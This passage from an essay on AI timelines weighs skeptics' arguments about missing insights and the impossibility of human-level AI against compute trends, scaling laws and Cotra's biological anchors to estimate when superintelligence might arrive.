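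LeCun thinks the missing insights concern the physical world. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds world models, systems that predict how a situation will change and how an action would affect it. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about two megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in total. A large language model is trained on about the same amount of data, as text that would take a person more than a thousand lifetimes to read. He concludes that text can't be the main route to human-level intelligence. However, most of what the eyes take in is repetitive, and people who are born blind grow up no less intelligent, which makes the comparison less persuasive.

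LeCun also has a mathematical objection to models that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1%, that is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. The formula is correct if mistakes can't be undone, but it doesn't apply to a model that notices a mistake and goes back to fix it.

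As a remedy, he proposes that AI predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every word or pixel, much as a driver predicts that a car will turn without predicting the reflections in its windows. Brooks agrees that world models are worth working on but complains that everyone has a different and convenient idea of what they are. Some developers want AI to learn a world model by playing video games. Brooks calls this "wacky" because a video game already contains a model of its world, which anyone with the source code could read.

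### New explanations

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks the field has been working on the wrong thing. In his essay *Creative Blocks*, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he wrote that AGI research had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. He thinks AGI is possible because the known laws of physics imply that a general-purpose computer can simulate any physical object, including a brain, given enough time and memory. But he thinks people don't understand how a mind creates new explanations.

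Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people gain knowledge by guessing at explanations, criticising them and discarding those that fail, rather than by extracting patterns from experience. On this view, a program that turns experience and reward into behaviour would be the wrong kind of program, however large. Language models haven't changed Deutsch's mind. In Sana's *The beginning of infinity*, a podcast interview from September 2025, he said they had made him perhaps twice as fast at writing, but that their direction was "almost the opposite" of the one that leads to AGI.

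Asked what would count as a sign of AGI, Deutsch said to look for a published theory of what general intelligence is. This makes his view difficult to test against what machines do. He had also argued in 2011 that no behavioural test could work, because an observer can't tell how much of the knowledge was in the program's input. But The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that he accepted a test from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Deutsch would be convinced if a future model solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it reached the solution. His condition that the model explain its choice of problem is close to Roitblat's point about autonomy.

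Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, reaches a similar conclusion from logic in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference. Deduction is working out what must follow from premises, induction is generalising from examples, and abduction is guessing what would explain a surprising fact, as when someone finds the kitchen floor wet and suspects that the dishwasher leaked. Larson argues that early AI automated deduction and machine learning automates induction, but that nobody knows how to automate abduction or build it from the other two. The "myth" of his title is the belief that a breakthrough is inevitable and already on its way, though he doesn't claim that one is impossible.

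Both men assume that we need a theory of the ability before we can build it, but the history of machine learning gives some reason to doubt this. AAAI's report observes that plausible reasoning, which gives likely answers without a guarantee, emerged in language models after training on vast amounts of text. Nobody wrote a theory of it first, and since abduction is one kind of plausible reasoning, it could emerge in the same way. This objection is weaker against Deutsch, who could accept that a model makes good guesses about wet floors and still ask whether it has ever produced a deep explanation that wasn't in its data.

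### Reliable symbolic reasoning

Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks are unreliable outside the range of their training data. His 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep learning is hitting a wall*, describes an image system that labelled an apple an iPod because someone had stuck a piece of paper saying "iPod" on it. Another system mistook an overturned bus on a snowy road for a snowplough. Marcus (2020) argued that AI can't become robust without what he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis call deep understanding.

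Marcus proposes combining neural networks with symbolic AI, which applies fixed rules to explicit statements. A program that follows the rules of arithmetic adds numbers of any length correctly, while a network trained on example sums may fail on numbers longer than those in its examples. Marcus repeated the case for hybrid systems in The New York Times in September 2025, where he also called for explicit world models and more built-in knowledge.

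Many researchers agree with him. For its report, AAAI asked AI researchers what minimum share of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least half, and 24.8% said three quarters or more. It's hard to know what they meant, though, since "half" could refer to the computation, the code or the difficulty of the problem.

Of all the proposed gaps, the need to combine neural networks with symbolic methods gives the least support for a long wait. If Marcus is right that this is what AI lacks, people already have most of the parts. Symbolic methods are as old as AI, and although how to combine them with neural networks is still an open question, engineers have been building hybrids for years. AlphaGo joined neural networks to a conventional search program, and some language models write proofs that a separate program checks.

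### Touch and dexterity

The most detailed recent argument comes from Brooks and is about robots' manual dexterity. Companies such as Tesla and Figure hope to teach humanoid robots manual work by training them on video of people doing it, following the success of end-to-end learning elsewhere in AI. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks replied that the famous successes of end-to-end learning all relied on people to prepare the input.

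Speech recognition systems usually work from processed sound. Engineers cut the signal into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands, using techniques from the telephone industry, which had worked out what a listener needs to hear. Image recognition improved rapidly with networks whose structure imitates cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. This structure helps the networks recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. Language models receive text that a separate program has already divided into tokens, using a vocabulary of about 50,000 for English. Writing is itself a technology for storing language and sending it.

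Nothing similar exists for touch, which nobody has a standard way to record, transmit or play back. Video doesn't capture it. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Biologists have found fifteen families of neurons involved in touch. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles and drops matches and takes about four times as long.

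Brooks also thinks the companies are training their robots to learn the wrong thing. The robots learn a policy, a rule that maps current sensor readings directly to an action. People seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go. Brooks expects robots will need to learn both the plan and the adjustments. He writes that it is "pure fantasy thinking" to expect a humanoid to do manual work as well as a person "any time within decades".

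This is strong evidence that video alone is poor training data for hands, but weaker evidence that a scientific insight is missing. Researchers have since trained speech systems on raw sound waves and vision systems without the cortex-like structure, so a network can later learn a front end that people once had to design. The woman with numb fingertips did light the match, using her eyes and the feeling in the rest of her hand. Some of what Brooks asks for is already under way. He describes an MIT project in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached and moves its fingers while sensors on the robot hand record touch.

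Dexterity also matters more for some milestones than for others. HLMI and full automation of labor both include manual work. Superintelligence requires only cognitive tasks, so a system could meet the definition without manual dexterity, unless intelligence needs a body to develop, as some researchers believe. AAAI's chapter on robots and other embodied systems sets out that position, but also finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to building such systems that match or exceed people.

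### What AI researchers think of scaling

AAAI's survey is the most quoted evidence that experts believe something is missing. In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. In *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End*, Landymore presented this result as a judgment on the industry's spending.

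The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer, so the percentages for a topic describe only the people who answered questions on it. Slightly over 55% took the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI. The panel of 24 researchers that produced the report included Brooks, Henry Kautz and Francesca Rossi, the last two of whom had answered Hanson's survey years before. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel found current systems weak at long-term planning, continual learning, episodic memory, causal reasoning and dealing with the physical world. These are largely the gaps that Brooks, Pearl and LeCun describe.

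We can't infer from the 76% how long the wait will be, because the question didn't ask for a date. Someone who expects AGI in 2032, after one important change to current methods, should answer "unlikely", and so should someone who expects it in 2400. The answers also depend on what respondents counted as a current approach. The work ended in spring 2025, when models that reason at length before answering were still new, and some respondents may have considered them part of scaling while others didn't. Still, the survey shows that a large majority of these researchers didn't believe at the time that scaling up current approaches would be enough to reach AGI.

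### From missing insights to a date

To get from "an insight is missing" to "centuries", you need the number of missing insights and the rate at which people find them. Suppose there are five, and each takes 30 years on average. If researchers can't start on one until they have found the one before, the average total is 5 × 30 = 150 years. If different groups can look for all five at once, the wait lasts until the slowest search succeeds. When each search has the same chance of success every year, that wait averages

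30 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 68 years

The fractions appear because the first of the five searches to succeed takes 30/5 years on average, the next takes another 30/4, and so on, until the last takes another 30. If the insights have to come in sequence but people find each one five times as fast, all five take 30 years on average.

| Assumption | Average wait | Chance of finishing within 30 years | Chance of waiting over 200 years |
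|---|---|---|---|
| Five insights in sequence, 30 years each | 150 years | 0.4% | 21% |
| Five insights in parallel, 30 years each | 68 years | 10% | 0.6% |
| Five insights in sequence, 6 years each | 30 years | 56% | practically none |
| One insight, 30 years | 30 years | 63% | 0.1% |

If each missing insight takes 30 years to find on average, an average wait of two centuries requires about seven insights found in sequence, or about 440 if people can search for them in parallel. So someone who expects superintelligence to take centuries has to believe that the insights are very rare, or that there are many of them and each depends on the last.

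It is unclear how many insights are missing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell named four areas that needed conceptual breakthroughs in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. This section describes at least five gaps, but some may have the same solution. For example, a robot that learned by acting in the world might acquire both causal models and a sense of touch. Deutsch thinks a single idea could be enough. He argues that humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the information needed must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. That suggests the missing program is short, but a short program can still take a very long time to find. The human genes also build on an ape's brain, which AI researchers don't have. There could also be more missing insights than anyone thinks, because researchers may not have noticed some of the gaps.

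Brooks's scorecard contains a short history of the ideas behind today's systems, which can be used to estimate how often such ideas arrive. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published their mathematical model of a neuron in 1943, and Frank Rosenblatt built a version with adjustable weights in 1957. Kunihiko Fukushima introduced convolutional networks in 1979, and backpropagation, the method for training networks with many layers, had taken shape by about 1982. The transformer, the design behind language models, dates from 2017. These five ideas span 74 years, with an average gap of 18.5 years, so five more would take about 93 years at the same pace. This estimate is rough, because a different historian would pick different ideas, and far more people work on AI now than in 1957. If AI systems take over part of the research, the past pace may not apply at all.

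An idea can also exist long before anyone sees its value, so the next missing idea may already be in print. About 30 years passed between backpropagation and the image-recognition results that made deep learning famous in 2012. Marcus himself wrote in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* that the general idea of deep learning wasn't new, and that growth in computing power and data had helped make it practical for the first time. Some of what looked like a missing insight in the 1990s was a shortage of compute. In 2018, Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and that somebody had already published papers on it. He was right on both counts, though he didn't know it would be language models.

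Few of the people who make these arguments conclude that human-level AI is centuries away. LeCun said in 2024 that his programme would take years, and perhaps a decade, to work. Marcus estimated in 2017 that human-level AI was decades away. Pearl and Larson are not known to have given a date. Deutsch doesn't give one either, but *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity* quotes him as writing in 2011 that once somebody solves the problem of creativity, programming AGI "will not be difficult".

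Brooks is the exception, with his date of 2200, but his forecasts for particular abilities give much earlier dates. He expects dexterous robot hands to be generally available between 2030 and 2040 ("I hope!"). He also expects deployed hands to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He says a robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog won't arrive before 2048, and one that understands people as a six-year-old does won't arrive before 2050. The last two are earliest dates, so they are compatible with 2200 but don't imply it.

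### Rutherford and Szilard

Russell agrees that important ideas are missing. Landymore quotes his view that the vast investments in scaling "always seemed to me to be misplaced". But Russell doesn't think we can safely assume a long wait, and in *Human Compatible* he gives an example from physics. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of his day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of the speech the next morning and went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons to split others.

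Rutherford was right that the methods he knew used more energy than they released, but he mistook the limits of those methods for the limits of the field. The sceptics in this section could be making the same mistake about AI, even if they are right about neural networks.

The obvious objection is that Russell picked his example with hindsight. People remember Szilard's walk because, unlike the walks of thousands of other physicists, it led to a breakthrough. If there were 100 great unsolved problems and each had a 1% chance of a sudden solution in any year, there would be about one such story a year, even though the chance for any particular problem would be only 1%. Physicists have worked on controlled fusion since the 1950s and have had many good ideas, but no fusion plant yet supplies electricity to the grid.

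I think the example shows that an expert's failure to see a route is weak evidence that no one will find one soon, but it doesn't show how often someone does. After his insight, Szilard still didn't know which element would sustain the reaction, and nobody did until after Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in 1938. The first reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after the walk. Russell didn't conclude from the story that AI was about to succeed. In the same book, he estimated that superintelligence would take about eighty years, which he called more conservative than the typical researcher's estimate.

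## Arguments that human-level AI is intractable or impossible

If human-level AI is only missing an idea, somebody could have that idea tomorrow, as Szilard did with the nuclear chain reaction. Some researchers make the stronger claim that human-level AI would take more computation than anyone will ever have, that no computer can do what human minds do, or that people can never model a mind well enough to build one. If any of these claims is right, nobody will build human-level AI, even centuries from now.

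These arguments raise the probability that human-level AI never arrives, but a forecaster's median won't change much unless she finds them fairly convincing. Suppose she gives human-level AI the same chance of arriving each year, with a median of 30 years. If she then assigns a 10% chance to its being impossible, her median moves to 35 years. At 40% it moves to 78 years, and at 50% she no longer has a median date. She also has to check exactly what each argument rules out, since a machine could outperform people even if it couldn't imitate them.

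### The Ingenia theorem

The most formal argument comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by training it on examples of human behaviour. She can collect error-free pairs of a situation and what a person did in it, and she can use any learning method, even one not yet invented. They also grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists. The question is whether she can find it in a realistic amount of time.

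Each situation s is a string of n bits. Out of all possible behaviours B, a smaller set B_s contains those that a person might show in that situation. Dr. Ingenia needs a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, for which

P(A(s) is in B_s) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the success rate of picking a behaviour at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat it. The margin can be tiny, provided it shrinks no faster than some power of n, such as 1/n³. She doesn't have to succeed every time, only with a probability that meets the same condition.

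Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of n, the size of the input in bits. With n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million. One that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, and every extra bit doubles the number. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" comes with evidence that someone can check quickly, such as whether a school can make a timetable with no clashes. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, though nobody has proved it.

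Van Rooij's group proves hardness by reduction, which means showing that a fast solution to the new problem would also solve an old one that is already known to be hard. The old problem is Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved hard in 2022. It supplies strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program below a certain size predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method M. Then anyone could solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

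1. Call the strings "situations" and the labels "behaviours", and run M on a sample of them.
2. Test the program that M produces on fresh examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
3. If that program beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that none does.

Since this would be a fast solution to a hard problem, M can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and they call present systems "decoys". They argue that if a system seems very human-like, nobody has tested it critically enough. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could quickly model each ability and quickly join the models together, they would have a fast method for building the whole mind, which the theorem excludes.

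### Structured data

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found an error in the reduction. M is supposed to learn from human behaviour, but step 1 runs it on strings that may have nothing to do with people, such as the output of a cipher. A method that learns well from people could fail on a cipher even though a perfect program exists, and step 3 would then give the wrong answer.

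The proof works only if the learning method M can learn from any data that an efficient process could generate. It shows that no fast method can learn from all such data, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s. Human behaviour may be easier to learn than the general case because it has a lot of structure. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and nobody would ever write most strings of letters. Similarly, making timetables is hard in general, but a village school with one teacher can do it in minutes.

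Guerzhoy shows that the argument, if sound, would also prove that tasks machines can already learn are intractable. Every step still holds if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard test of image recognition, yet neural networks have learned to label those photographs well since 2012. The same proof would imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

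Van Rooij stresses that the theorem covers only data that an efficient process can generate, not arbitrary data. Guerzhoy replies that this still includes ciphers and gibberish. A better defence might be that people can carry out almost any procedure with pen and paper, including encryption, so some human behaviour is as unpredictable as a cipher. But another person couldn't predict that behaviour without the key either, so it's odd to require a human-like machine to do so.

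The reply doesn't prove that a machine can learn to behave like a person. Every learning method has inductive biases, built-in tendencies to find some patterns more easily than others. Convolutional networks succeeded with images because their biases suited images. Perhaps nobody will ever find biases that suit human behaviour as a whole, but nobody has proved that, and a proof would have to start from a precise mathematical description of human behaviour.

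Even if the theorem were repaired, it would apply only to imitating people. Dr. Ingenia's program succeeds when it does what a person might do. That standard is reasonable for a cognitive scientist who wants to explain people, but wrong for superintelligence. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would choose once in 10,000 times, and the move helped it win. Developers can also train a system on whether it wins a game or whether its proof passes a checker, and neither signal depends on how people behave.

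### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas published an argument in 1961 that is about all computers, however they get their programs. The physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). It starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules precise enough for a machine to check every proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts G. A consistent F therefore can't prove G, so G is true.

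Lucas and Penrose apply Gödel's incompleteness theorem to a computer that does mathematics. Everything the computer can ever prove corresponds to some formal system F, so it can't prove F's Gödel sentence, G. They argue that a human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. Since this works for every F, they conclude that no computer can match the mathematician.

The standard objection, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised in 1960, is that Gödel's reasoning proves only "if F is consistent, then G is true", and F can prove that too. To assert G itself, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. This is easy to accept for a simple system, but here F would have to be a complete description of the mathematician's own reasoning, and nobody knows whether human reasoning is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic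 from principles that seemed obvious to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. So a mathematician could be a machine without being able to tell that her own G is true.

Lucas answered that people withdraw a claim when they discover a contradiction, while an inconsistent formal system can prove anything, including that 1 = 2. But a program can also withdraw claims. Alan Turing had told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that theorems of this kind apply only to machines that never make mistakes. Penrose later restricted his argument to conclusions that mathematicians consider beyond doubt after careful checking, though Frege's principles, which proved inconsistent, might once have passed that test.

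The philosopher C. H. Whitely gave a shorter reply in 1962, based on the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently say it's true, but this doesn't make them cleverer than Lucas.

If the argument were sound, there would be some truths that people can recognise and a given computer can't. That might matter little in practice, because mathematicians do nearly all their work within standard axioms and almost never need the corresponding G. A computer confined to the same axioms could still find proofs that no person would. Penrose would say the gap shows that people have a more general capacity for understanding, which no computation can produce. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that Penrose allows that human thought may be some kind of computation, but not one that an ordinary computer can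 perform. In that case, a machine with different hardware, built to exploit the same physics as the brain, might be able to perform it.

### Minds as complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that nobody can write the program human-level AI would need. They are materialists, and their argument doesn't rely on special physics. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* condenses it to four steps: human-level AI requires emulating the kind of system that produces human intelligence, that system is complex, nobody can model a complex system well enough for a computer to emulate it, and so human-level AI is impossible. Saba (2022), in a review with the same title as the book, called this "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI".

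"Complex" has a technical meaning here. Simon (2023) lists seven features of complex systems from the book, including chaos, in which small differences at the start can grow into large ones; a steady supply of energy that keeps the system from settling down; and a shifting boundary between the system and its surroundings.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument in terms of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average along one history, over a long enough time, equals the average over all possible histories. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average multiplier is 1.05, so players who start with $1 have an average of about $131 after 100 rounds. But a player who wins 50 rounds and loses 50 has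 0.9⁵⁰ dollars, or about half a cent. A few enormous winners raise the average, so it is a poor guide to what will happen to any one player.

Machine learning has a similar problem when the future differs from the past. A low error on the training data is good evidence of a low error later only if the later data come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep producing situations that no earlier sample represents. They take intelligence to be the ability to respond well to such situations without preparation.

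They also answer Deutsch's argument that a computer could simulate a brain, pointing out that it rests on a conjecture and that a simulation would need the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. Even a perfect simulation would follow only one possible history of one brain. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will copy a brain particle by particle, but AI developers aren't trying to do that.

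Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) objects that Landgrebe and Smith's book shows at most that human-level AI is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques, not that it is logically impossible. Machines that work well without a complete model are also a problem for the book's argument. The atmosphere is chaotic and constantly supplied with energy by the sun, so computer models can't forecast its details more than about two weeks ahead. Yet they predict tomorrow's weather better than any person could unaided. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models can be useful, and they count all of inanimate nature as complex. So we can't infer from a system's complexity how well a machine can deal with it.

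The lack of a guarantee also doesn't show that a machine will fail. People have no guarantee that tomorrow will resemble their past experience, and no complete model of their surroundings, but they usually cope. A superintelligence would have to cope better than people do, which is a much lower standard than predicting everything. If Landgrebe and Smith are right about modelling, a faithful copy of a mind is impossible. To rule out a machine that outperforms people, they would also have to show that only a faithful copy can respond well to new situations.

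They make a testable prediction that machines will fail constantly renewed tests that use material absent from their training. They concede that models have made measurable but more modest progress on tests designed to exclude memorised answers. AI systems have since proved open conjectures whose proofs nobody had written down.

### Evolution as an existence proof

One reply to all these arguments is that evolution, an unplanned physical process, already produced human intelligence through variation and selection. People can plan and copy what works, so they should be able to produce it too.

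Guerzhoy argues that anyone who thinks producing human-level language is intractable for every physical process faces a dilemma. Human-level language arose on Earth, so either the supposedly hard problems have fast solutions (P = NP) or something exponentially unlikely happened. He thinks P = NP, though an unpopular view, is easier to accept than such a coincidence.

Critics can argue that human intelligence evolved by a rare coincidence, and that our existence isn't evidence against this, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone on them to ask the question. Even if it evolves on only one planet in 10³⁰, the inhabitants of that planet will still find that evolution produced them. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this objection in 2012 and looked for evidence that avoids it. Octopuses and crows evolved considerable intelligence on branches separate from ours, and our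 existence didn't depend on theirs. This suggests that the steps to a clever animal aren't extremely unlikely. But human language evolved only once, as far as anyone knows, so the step from clever animals to human-level intelligence could still be extremely unlikely.

Penrose can reply that evolution used physics that computers lack. If so, the human brain shows that matter can think, but not that a program can. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that a programmer needs a mathematical model, while evolution never did. This reply is less convincing for trained networks, because developers choose a training procedure and don't write out the finished model. However, Landgrebe and Smith think training can't produce an adequate model either.

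Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human-level AI is possible in principle, but quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are too. Their theorem is compatible with human evolution because evolution didn't have to match a given set of behaviours. It kept whatever reproduced, and people were one result. But engineers who select for ability, whether or not the product resembles a person, don't have to match human behaviour either.

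The existence of people is good evidence that a physical process can produce human-level intelligence, and weaker evidence that an ordinary computer can. We can't infer from it how long engineers will need. Evolution took more than three billion years and operated across the whole planet, so the answer depends on how much of that process engineers can skip.

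## The case from growing computing power and measured trends

People who expect superintelligence within decades think engineers can skip most of evolution's work and will soon have enough computing power for the rest. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, argues that investment, hardware quality and software efficiency are all growing exponentially. AI that could fully substitute for people would bring returns on the scale of the whole economy, so companies and governments have good reason to keep spending. Human abilities may also cover only a small part of the range of possible intelligence, in which case AI would pass through the human range quickly. In chess and Go, programs went from matching the best players to far surpassing them within years.

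A chess program was playing at the level of a club amateur by 1967, but none beat the world champion in a match until 1997. Crossing the human range took 30 years, which is a long time but still much less than centuries. But to predict a date from the growth of inputs such as computing power, a forecaster has to know that ability rises with them, and roughly how much more input human-level AI needs.

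### How fast the inputs grow

The compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 each dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance every year. Multiplied together, these two rates give 5.2-fold growth a year, which is consistent with the growth in compute.

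The largest training run of known size, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fourfold to sixfold each year (90% interval). Much larger runs are already possible. The biggest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, a common AI chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of full speed, it would do about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, ten times as many as Grok 4 took.

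The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If supply keeps lagging, the largest run will take a growing share of the world's chips, which can't go on for long.

Better algorithms add to the effect of growing compute. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), researchers from Epoch AI and MIT estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an improvement of about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Combined with the growth in compute, it implies that effective compute grows about 14-fold a year, somewhat faster than the tenfold that Genewein and colleagues estimate.

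Algorithmic progress is the least certain of the inputs, and it may not be independent of the others. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Improvements that help models of any size accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over the older design grows with model size. If so, part of what people call algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, and would slow if compute growth slowed.

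Somebody also has to pay for the growing computing power. In late 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group Kokotajlo belongs to, put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, close to the whole world's output, around the end of 2031. The forecasters give this extrapolation some weight but admit there is "something silly" about it, because every earlier technology sector that grew so fast eventually levelled off.

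### Scaling laws

Developers kept buying more compute partly because they could predict some of its benefit. The best-known scaling law comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained over 400 language models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token of a text. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The other two terms are the extra loss from a finite model and finite data. The constants A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they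 shrink as N and D grow. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations.

Hoffmann's group estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of training data, which gives

L = 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937

With ten times the weights and ten times the data, the training run needs a hundred times the compute, and the formula gives

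L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.814

A hundredfold increase in computing power halves the avoidable part of the loss, from 0.247 to 0.124. At fivefold growth a year, that increase takes just under three years. Researchers at Epoch AI later re-estimated the constants from the same experiments, and with their values the avoidable loss falls by slightly more than half.

The formula predicts a model's loss but not what the model can do. A model with a loss of 1.937 typically gives the right token a probability of 14%, and a larger model with a loss of 1.814 typically gives it 16%. These figures don't show whether the larger model can prove a theorem.

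Measures of ability rise as inputs grow, but not at a fixed rate. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many test results into one score. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. Models without such reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. The long-run growth in training compute doesn't explain the difference, which suggests that the new training methods and the extra compute used for answering mattered a great deal. The acceleration supports short timelines, but also makes it harder to predict a date from training compute alone.

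### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much compute would be enough for transformative AI, which she defined as AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Nobody could measure this directly, so she used the human brain and its history as reference points, or "biological anchors".

She started from an estimate that a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, though the true figure could be a hundred times higher or lower. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person's brain has done about 10²⁴ operations by adulthood. This is the lifetime anchor, the lowest of the set. The highest is the evolution anchor, which counts the operations done by every nervous system among our ancestors and their contemporaries over about a billion years. Most of these animals were tiny and worm-like, but there were so many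 that together they did about 10²⁵ operations a second. Over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to about 10⁴¹ operations.

The other anchors lie between these two. Three of them assume a neural network about as powerful as a brain and ask how much compute it would take to train one with known methods. The answer depends on how long the network has to act before it finds out whether it did well. If that takes seconds, each lesson is cheap, but if it takes months, each lesson requires far more computation. The last anchor assumes a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. Cotra gave each anchor a weight:

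| Anchor | Weight |
|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% |
| Neural network, feedback after a short time | 20% |
| Neural network, feedback after a medium time | 30% |
| Neural network, feedback after a long time | 15% |
| Genome | 10% |
| Evolution | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that none of the anchors is high enough. She then forecast how quickly chips would get cheaper, spending would grow and algorithms would improve, and arrived at a median of about 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

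For anyone who expects a wait of centuries, the evolution anchor matters most, because it is meant as an upper bound. If evolution needed 10⁴¹ operations to produce human intelligence, engineers with that much compute should be able to do the same, even if they understand intelligence no better than they do now. When compute grows g-fold a year, the time it takes to get from a run of 10²⁷ operations to one of 10⁴¹ is

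t = 14 / log₁₀ g

Epoch AI recommends a baseline of four- to fivefold future growth a year, before allowing for bottlenecks. With g = 4.5, the wait is about 21 years. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year and the wait is about 12 years. Starting instead from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations adds less than six months.

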